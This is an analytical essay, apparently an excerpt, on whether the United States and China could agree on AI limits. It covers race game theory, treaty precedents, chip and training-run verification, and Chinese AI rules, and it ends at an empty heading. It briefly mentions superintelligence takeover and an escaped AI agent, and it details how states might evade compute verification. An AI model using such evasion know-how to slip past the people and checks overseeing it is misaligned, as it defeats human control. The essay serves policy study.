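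The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that AI is a normal technology in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues against the views that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress, and that people can keep it safe through control without alignment (giving it the goals its makers intend). In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts that AI looks normal in the job market so far, but thinks its risks are different because even developers do not know what abilities the next model will have.

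The Medicare incident in Australia fits this reply better than it fits the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, but OpenAI's model caused trouble in another country before any customer had used it. Better security at the Australian end might have kept the model out, though, and they had already argued for putting the main defences there.

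They extend that argument in their 2026 reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute). They write that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it acts on harm that has not happened, burdens people who would not cause it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In their view, limiting who may have powerful models delays others by at most a few months. They would put the effort into "resilience", the capacity to withstand harm and recover. Examples include paying experts to find weaknesses in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

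Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this requires many agencies to do ordinary policymaking well, and that the US government is not good at it. The Michigan agency's record adds to that concern, because it took almost two years to stop a program that was wrong most of the time. Companies cannot use Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restrictions to justify resisting rules on present harms. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their case does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

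### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) questions whether everyday harm and catastrophe are separate subjects. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one event such as a superintelligence takeover ends or cripples civilisation, with "accumulative" risk. In the latter, smaller failures spread through connected economic, political and military systems and weaken them until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse.

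In her example, set in 2040, fakes have made it hard to know what is true, and hijacked household devices attack power grids. Surveillance has changed how people behave, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. For example, people who don't trust what they are told will not follow instructions in a blackout.

The scenario shows how such a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate its likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's concern about gradual damage but doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence. If she is right, some harms that look domestic become international through the systems they weaken. For example, a run of AI-driven errors in American banks could affect China through financial markets. Her argument supports including only some everyday AI in a US-China agreement, because other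 harms, such as those from an essay detector in Tennessee, could not spread this way.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes a way for the two camps to work together without settling who is right. It borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people accept the same measure for different reasons. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the deeper dispute will not end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. Stix and Maas suggest four areas for AI: norms for publishing risky research, limits on military uses, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from hidden manipulation by those in power.

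They were writing about scholars, and the list looks different for the US and Chinese governments. Military uses are already under discussion. Manipulation by those in power is a poor subject for talks with a government that censors its internet, and the two sides would be unlikely to agree on what counts as disinformation. Fraud would be a better choice than either. A security official may care about it because the same methods can steal passwords to a power station, and a consumer official may care because pensioners lose their savings.

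Narayanan and Kapoor point out that releasing open models helps resilience if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. A treaty that restricts those models therefore can't satisfy both people who see AI as normal technology and people who expect superintelligence. Reporting requirements can satisfy both groups. Narayanan and Kapoor list mandatory reports of harmful events among the policies that would help whatever AI becomes, and the planned US-China incident channel needs much the same information. If the two governments agreed on a common form for reports, a safety agency could use it for a faulty toy and a security agency for an escaped AI agent.

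Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out the limits of what the parties agree on. They worry most about agreements that state only a broad principle. Their example, "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", would not require either government to collect any reports.

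## Whether each government would gain by keeping an agreement

Even a precise agreement will fail if either government does better by breaking it. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their most powerful AI or to race. The scores used here are invented. If both restrain their AI, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and take risks without getting ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table lists the American score first.

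| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States scores higher by racing, whatever China does. If China holds back, racing earns the United States 4 instead of 3, and if China races, it earns 1 instead of 0. China faces the same scores, so both race and get 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone would not help, because it doesn't change the scores.

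### If the winner also suffers

The score of 4 applies only if the winner can control what it has built. If an unsafe winner also suffers, racing alone might be worth only 2. The United States would then do better by holding back if China does, and neither country would gain by leaving an agreement first. But a government that expects the other to race would still race too, because racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so mutual racing is also stable. With these scores, Washington should hold back only if it thinks Beijing is at least as likely to hold back as to race.

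The risk needed to change the game depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster reduces the lone racer's 4 to 0, racing alone is worth less than 3 once the chance of disaster exceeds one in four. If the government scores a disaster at −20, that threshold falls to one in 24. Both governments also have to see the danger. If Washington values racing alone at 2 but Beijing still values it at 4, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, expecting this, will race too.

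### Keeping a promise over time

Because governments make this choice repeatedly, an agreement can hold even in the first game, where a country scores 4 by racing while the other holds back. Suppose each country holds back for as long as the other does, and races forever once it catches the other cheating. A cheater then gains one point in the period when it cheats (4 instead of 3) and loses two points in every later period (1 instead of 3).

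Whether a government gains by keeping the agreement depends on the weight, *d*, that it gives to the next period compared with the present one. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good if *d* is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. Most governments that care at all about the next few years would meet that condition.

Secrecy makes the condition much harder to meet. A government that cheats undetected for *k* periods collects 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 1/3. If a period lasts three months, the weight *d* must be at least about 0.76 when a secret project stays hidden for a year (*k* = 4), and at least about 0.87 when it stays hidden for two years (*k* = 8).

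Carrying out the threat to race forever would also hurt the country that made it, and a mistaken accusation would destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. A milder penalty would do less damage after a mistake, but it would deter less.

### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the winner's chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

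The table applies their formulas with a maximum skill of 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's skill, even their own | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More information usually makes this race more dangerous. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety just enough to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know anyone's skill, including its own, has less reason to cut it. More rivals usually raise the risk too, though they can lower it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would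 therefore reduce the number of racers only if each government could make its own companies comply.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model in which the two countries are the players. Each can pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. If their concern is between these two levels, both would prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

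The United States leads China narrowly in models and widely in computing power, so which case fits the two countries depends partly on the measure used. The lopsided case gives reason to doubt that a long American lead would by itself persuade China to slow down.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence is largely open letters and polls, including a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. But their model depends on the fears of the two governments, and a poll is weak evidence of Xi's. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

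Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady pace. When the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is always the better choice. If it is high, constant racing by both companies is not stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while. At intermediate levels, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable, much as in the second game above.

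Slowing down first can be a mistake even when it costs little. In one example, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make it race.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a company that limits itself to the pace of that research gives up less growth. This supports the modest exchanges of test methods that advocates of narrow cooperation want, if those exchanges speed up the research. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company that races in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint therefore lasts only if companies reveal new models soon enough.

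Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness, while Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous. The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams have no agreement to enforce, so they use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a company can respond when it sees its rival speeding up. Ideally, inspectors could confirm that each country was keeping to a limit without revealing how close it was to the next breakthrough.

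### A different game for everyday AI

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and standard-setting as a coordination problem. Rules for everyday AI are easier still, because each country gets much of the benefit whatever the other does.

Suppose a rule on hiring tools is worth 2 points, after costs, to the country that adopts it, and a common test adds 1 point for each country by making trade easier. If China has no rule, the United States gets 2 points by adopting one and 0 otherwise. If China has a rule based on the same test, the United States gets 3 points by adopting one too. Both countries should therefore protect their job applicants, whatever the other does. Neither government could gain by secretly abandoning its rule, because its own workers would be harmed first.

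The governments may still disagree about whose test to use, since each will prefer one that its companies already pass. Once they settle on a test, though, a country that drops it loses the trade benefit. Some evidence suggests that removing regulatory differences helps trade. In the 2020 Phase One deal, China agreed to remove some unscientific barriers to American food. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, credits this change with helping some farm exports more than China's promises to buy American goods did.

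Exported products are an exception. If Chinese officials inspect a talking toy that only American children will use, China pays for the inspection and the United States benefits. Each government could agree to check its own exports if the other did the same, but both would be tempted to save money by checking less. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one, because the importing country can buy a toy, test it and block the next shipment.

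### The 2015 promise on hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. It is a useful precedent for AI because both countries agreed not to do something they could do in secret.

The number of known intrusions fell sharply. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, followed 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them into American networks. Intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters in June 2016 that China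 seemed to be keeping its promise.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets, and just before the summit it was reportedly preparing sanctions. NDTV reported that the steepest drop came in the summer before the two presidents met. The prospect of an agreement, or of sanctions without one, may have contributed to that drop, but the agreement cannot have caused the earlier decline.

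The figures are also incomplete because FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, mostly through its own customers and products. It could have mistaken hackers who became quieter for hackers who had stopped. Even so, it found 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Some of the stolen material, such as navigation technology, could have served either military or commercial purposes, which made it hard to prove that the agreement had been broken.

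Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. The countries were also in a trade war by then, so China may have thought it had less to lose by provoking Washington.

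The agreement probably helped for a time, while the United States could detect many of the intrusions and credibly threaten a penalty. An AI agreement would also require the ability to detect violations and a credible penalty, but a secret training run may be harder to detect than a break-in at a company that is looking for intruders.

### The Phase One trade deal

The Phase One deal had the opposite weakness. Anyone with customs data could see whether China was keeping its main promise, but the promise was unrealistic and the penalty did not work. USTR's *United States and China Reach Phase One Trade Agreement* (2019), an announcement from the US trade office, called the deal "historic and enforceable". China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion.

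Bown calculated that China bought $288.8 billion, or 57% of the total it had promised. This was $13.6 billion less than two years of purchases at the 2017 level, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion. It did best on farm goods, at 83% of the target, and much worse on energy, at 37%.

The pandemic was partly responsible for the shortfall in Chinese purchases, particularly for the collapse in travel. But the targets had been doubtful from the start. American energy companies had reportedly told the Trump administration in January 2020 that they could not supply enough, and Boeing was struggling to sell aircraft after two crashes. Most American tariffs also stayed in place. By June 2020, China had made only 54% of the purchases due by then, and it never caught up. In early 2022, an American trade official said it was "really clear" that China had not met its commitment (Lawder, *U.S.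 December Exports to China Drop, Cementing 'Phase 1' Purchases Shortfall*).

A promise to limit training runs would be more realistic than a purchase target in one respect, because a government can more easily forbid its companies to do something than guarantee how much they will buy. Despite the missed targets, Bown credits the Phase One deal with stopping the rise in tariffs, and thinks its commitments on farm trade barriers, intellectual property and financial services were worth keeping. A missed target in an AI agreement need not ruin the rest of it, provided that negotiators do not make every commitment depend on that target.

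### What could break a deal at home

A government has less reason to keep an agreement that it expects to collapse anyway. In the repeated game, the weight on the next period is multiplied by the chance that the agreement will survive until then. Suppose the weight is 0.9 before that multiplication, a period lasts three months and cheating stays hidden for a year. A government then gains from restraint only if the agreement has at least about an even chance of lasting the year.

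Elections affect that chance. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but *Where China sees the danger in a wounded Trump* (Feng, 2026) points out that Trump can still use his executive powers abroad. Feng thinks the defeat could make Trump harder for Xi to predict. Trump's successor could drop a non-binding agreement in January 2029 without anyone's approval. In June, *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* (Seth, 2026) had already reported resistance from Congress and within the administration.

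Xi faces no such election, though his party holds its next national congress in about a year. Feng reports that purges have removed dozens of senior political and military figures, so an American negotiator cannot assume that the same Chinese officials will still be in their posts next year. An agreement based on Xi's personal authority may be more stable than one based on Trump's, but its stability is hard to judge from outside.

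Disputes over other issues could also end an AI deal. The trade truce runs only until early 2027, and allegations of Chinese spying preceded the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Spy scandal and midterm defeat heat up Trump's Asia visit* (2026). But neither government has abandoned talks over every dispute. *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (Xu, 2026) reports that China condemned the tariffs the United States imposed in July but held off retaliating. The AI talks went ahead in September.

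Companies can push a government toward cooperation or away from it. The US trade office kept tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods after American businesses asked it to, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*. By contrast, before the Shenzhen summit, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) said American technology executives would probably press for more leniency for their companies in China.

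AI companies have changed their position on racing. In 2025, according to *Against racing to AGI*, most of the industry leaders who expected AGI soon wanted the United States to race for it. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Their support would make a limit easier to pass in Washington. They might withdraw it once they see a detailed text, though, since Asia Society expects companies to push back even against the voluntary, classified testing in the June executive order.

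Staff turnover is a less visible problem. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US president changed, mainly because, according to Asia Society, it relied on diplomats and White House staff instead of technical agencies. Moving the work to such an agency would help only if its leaders stayed. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of CAISI, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The head of China's Cyberspace Administration, Zhuang Rongwen, has held his post since 2018.

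Rules on everyday AI depend less on who attends the talks. If the talks collapsed, job applicants in an American state with a law on hiring tools would still want it enforced, and courts could still enforce it. The state would lose the benefit of a common test with China, but it would have no reason to repeal the law.

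## Whether compliance could be checked

Secret cheating makes an agreement hard to sustain, so each government needs verification, a way to check that the other is doing what it promised. Most proposals for verifying limits on frontier AI start with the chips.

Training a model takes algorithms, data, electricity and chips. Algorithms and data fit on a drive that one person can carry, and electricity has many other uses, but the chips for a frontier model fill a building and are used for little besides AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore think that accounting for chips would be less intrusive than accounting for anything else (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). The supply chain is also short, with only three companies making the fast memory that these chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

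### How many chips a banned run would need

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This assumed rate is roughly 40% of an H100's maximum, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another. A run at the threshold takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11, chip-seconds. To finish it in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), a developer needs about 29,000 chips.

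The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. Its power figures and descriptions draw on Koopmanschap and Barten, who estimate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts. Treaty proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 FLOP (in MIRI's draft) to 10^27 FLOP.

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | What an observer outside would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | A huge industrial site |
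| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | A large data centre with its own cooling plant |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | A building with cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | About three shipping containers |

A site for the 10^26-operation training run is hard to hide. A cheater could use fewer chips, but the run would take about 290 days even with 10,000 of them.

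A small model that ranks job applicants might take only 10^20 FLOP to train, which one chip can do in just under three days. The training would not noticeably change a building's electricity bill, and inspectors looking for it would have to examine ordinary office computers. Baker and colleagues leave such small models out of their plans, partly to limit government overreach.

### What each method can show

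Baker and colleagues divide checking compliance into four questions: whether the declared computing happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. A cheater will exploit whichever question inspectors are least able to answer, so the whole system is only about as reliable as the weakest of the four checks.

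| Method | What it shows | Secrets at risk | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply-chain records | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Customers and locations | Partly; sales records exist, a full register does not |
| Satellite images and power data | Where the large sites are | Few | Yes, for sites above about 10 MW |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout and equipment | Yes |
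| Recording devices outside the chips | Roughly what work the chips did | Anything a hidden spying function could collect | As prototypes |
| Recording functions inside the chips | Which code and data the chips used | Models, data and code, if security fails | Some parts exist, but not securely enough |
| Checks of training records | Whether the declared training produced the model | Models, data and code | In research |
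| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever else staff know | Yes, but with unknown reliability |
| Intelligence | Any violation that spies can uncover | Potentially everything | Yes, but with unknown reliability |

### Finding the chips

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for more than thirty simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A register that tracks each new chip from the factory would stop that number from growing, but somebody would still have to find the untraced chips already in use.

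A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

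Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this as one of the most effective of ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. It works only on running chips, so it doesn't help with chips in a warehouse. They also give a high rating to asking a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips. They rate paper records lowest because people can forge them. They suggest that the same checks could later support an international agreement.

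Satellite images work well for finding large data centres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. The test was small, and nobody was trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Finding a data centre also doesn't show how its owner uses it, as Baker and colleagues point out. Satellite images are therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

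Inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers, but they need to guard against deception. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and that one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the identity of their hosts and confirm that the machines work.

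Even an honest count leaves a gap, because a chip looks the same after a banned training run as it did before.

### Finding out what the chips did

A chip's power use gives some clues about whether it is training a model. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. The pattern is much less regular when chips answer customers' questions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside a data centre. The meter detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute readings.

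That rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant site, so officials could not treat one alarm as proof of a violation. They would have to combine many readings, as Kimpson and colleagues do. The results come entirely from a model of a data centre. Other researchers have measured real hardware, but on a much smaller scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, uses measurements from a single H200 GPU.

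Another approach is to record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this where the group connects to the outside world. The records would help inspectors check a company's account of what its declared chips did, but they could not reveal undeclared chips.

Functions built into the chips could allow the most exact checks. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari notes that its designers built the counters to find faults, not to resist a cheating owner. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. On that schedule, if chipmakers started now, the meters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034.

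The two governments would also have to trust each other's chips. An American inspector has little reason to trust the readings from a meter inside a Huawei chip, and a Chinese inspector may distrust one inside an Nvidia chip. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading chip companies. If a flaw could not be fixed, owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

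*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) favours devices outside the chips, which engineers might design and install in as little as several months. Older factories can make them, and both governments can take samples apart to look for spying functions. But Baker and colleagues warn that precise checks might need a device for every chip, or millions of devices.

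### Checking training records without seeing them

Training records could show whether a company trained a model as it said. The company saves copies of the model at regular points, along with the data it used in between. An inspector picks a few stretches of the training at random and repeats the calculations to see whether one copy leads to the next.

If a company has falsified a tenth of its stretches, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9^30). This assumes that each check works and that the company cannot change its records after learning which stretches the inspector has chosen.

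Those records contain a company's most valuable secrets, and neither government would hand them to the other. Harack and colleagues suggest a way round this:

1. As the chips work, verified equipment produces a short code from the data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but any later change to the data would no longer match it.
2. The two governments build and guard a neutral data centre together.
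3. The company sends its encrypted records there, and the computers check them against the codes.
4. The computers run the agreed tests and release only the results, which may be no more than a pass or a fail.

Nobody has built such a centre. AI agents might eventually run the tests, and Baker and colleagues point out that the agents have one advantage over human auditors because operators can erase what the agents have learned.

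### Staff and spies

A government that wanted to cheat would need people to help it, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An agreement could guarantee staff regular private meetings with inspectors, limit the questions to possible violations and reward honest reports.

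Governments could set this up quickly, but nobody knows how well it would work. A small, loyal and closely watched team might keep a secret for years, and the team could be even smaller as AI does more of the research. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but a government may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its sources.

### Time and money

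Harack and colleagues concluded that governments could not in 2025 verify rules on how data centres train and run AI, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but expect that cheaters could evade the technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Serious work on tools for checking compliance has hardly begun. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, about the price of 137 H100s. The engineering firm Amodo is testing its equipment on one rack of H200 chips. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that a startup, Lucid Computing, runs a separate test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. It also reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government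 in July 2026 to support this kind of work. Amodo builds the hardware, so it has an interest in whether compliance can be checked.

Even if verification worked at first, it would not work indefinitely. Better methods and chips will keep shrinking the site a cheater needs, and developers are learning to train models across distant sites. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI while governments prepare defences, not as a permanent barrier.

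### Chemical and biological weapons

Researchers often compare AI verification with nuclear inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the two mechanism by mechanism. The chemical and biological weapons treaties offer a clearer contrast, because the United States and China belong to both, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

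The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Governments declare their chemical weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit the declared sites. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

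The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's 41-member council vote to stop it, whereas MIRI's draft treaty requires consensus to approve one. But no government used the convention's procedure in its first 25 years, so a strong right to inspect may go unused.

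During such an inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. This sensibly protects a chemical company's secrets, but AI inspectors could not accept it because they would need to examine the computers.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments had suspicions, particularly after anthrax from a military site killed at least 66 people in 1979, but they learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. A large workforce may therefore not expose a secret programme quickly.

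Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the biological weapons treaty until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would fail to catch cheaters and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Both objections also apply to AI.

The two treaties differ partly because of what inspectors would have to find. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, while a laboratory can grow a biological one from a small sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. A training run of 10^26 FLOP resembles a chemical weapon in this respect because it needs a large, unusual site. Small models and copies of large ones are closer to biological weapons.

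### Checking everyday AI

An auditor can test whether a hiring tool is fair without counting chips or seeing the model's code. For the retail chain's ranking tool, the auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant took a year of parental leave. If the tool ranks the applicant who took leave lower in 800 of the pairs, the auditor has found that it penalizes parental leave.

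A clerk could sometimes check compliance by reviewing a random sample of case files. In Michigan, 85% of the MiDAS system's automatic fraud findings were wrong, so a random sample of 50 would have contained about 42 mistakes. The state could have checked such a sample before it took anyone's wages.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

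A public register, such as China's register of algorithms, can show officials which systems exist, but not whether those systems treat people fairly. Complaints can reveal faults that no auditor thought to test for, but only if people know that software played a part in the decision, and rejected applicants often don't. Courts can order a company to produce its records and pay compensation, but Michigan's claimants waited years to be compensated.

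All of this can happen inside one country. Chinese inspectors in an American benefits office would learn little that American auditors could not, and they would see private files on thousands of people. Neither government has much need for such visits or is likely to allow them. A regulator can test even a foreign chatbot without going abroad, by opening an account.

The two kinds of checking overlap where everyday AI runs on very large models. Baker and colleagues count both training models and running them on a large scale among the activities that governments could verify. If the United States and China agreed on a child-safety test for the most popular chatbots, devices in a data centre might one day confirm that a company was using the version that had passed, but they could not show whether a school had let eight-year-olds use it unsupervised.

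### Now, later or not at all

The table applies this evidence to commitments that the two governments have made or might consider. "Later" assumes several years of serious effort.

| Commitment | When could someone check it? | How? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an incident channel working | Now | Test messages |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Now, in part | Experts can test what they receive, but may not know what is missing |
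| Declare all data centres above 10 MW | Now, unless a government hides one | Satellite images and inspections |
| Register all new AI chips | Soon | Factory records, location checks and inspections |
| Keep training runs below 10^26 FLOP | Later | Recording devices and checks of training records |
| Keep training runs below 10^24 FLOP | Later for known sites; perhaps never for hidden ones | The same methods, plus whistleblowers and intelligence |
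| Report every serious AI incident | Not reliably | Only if the incident becomes known some other way |
| Stop research on better training methods | Not reliably | Whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | Hardly at all | Intelligence and limited demonstrations |
| Test hiring tools for bias | Now, within each country | Audits, complaints and courts |

Military promises are the hardest to check, and the two governments have already made one about nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues expect that verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be limited after five years of work. Armed forces will not show a rival how their command systems work. Even if they did, an inspector could confirm that an officer has to approve an attack, but not how carefully the officer would consider it in a war.

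## Whether Chinese and American rules for everyday AI could be joined

Auditors need rules to test a hiring tool or chatbot against, and China and the United States have written their rules separately. The two countries could connect these rules through mutual recognition, in which each regulator accepts the other's labels or safety tests but otherwise applies its own law. This works only where both countries already impose similar duties.

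### Chinese law

China has no single AI statute. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies regulate one kind of service at a time, under broader laws on cybersecurity and personal data. According to an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover systems that pick videos, rank search results or dispatch workers. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023 and rules on generative AI in August 2023.

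A company must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The filing describes the algorithm and includes the company's own safety assessment. Generative AI services of this kind need approval before release, and the national standard for their security assessment lists 31 kinds of risk. Nine are forms of discrimination, such as by sex or age, and eight are kinds of content that the standard treats as contrary to "core socialist values".

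Since June 2025, companies in China may not make a face scan the only way for people to prove their identity if another method would work. They need a parent's consent to scan a child under 14, and must register with the authorities once they hold face data on 100,000 people.

China's newest rules cover chatbots that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). Earlier rules gave little guidance on such products, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 ten government departments issued rules on ethics reviews for AI, and the Cyberspace Administration asked for comments on draft rules for digital humans.

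### American law

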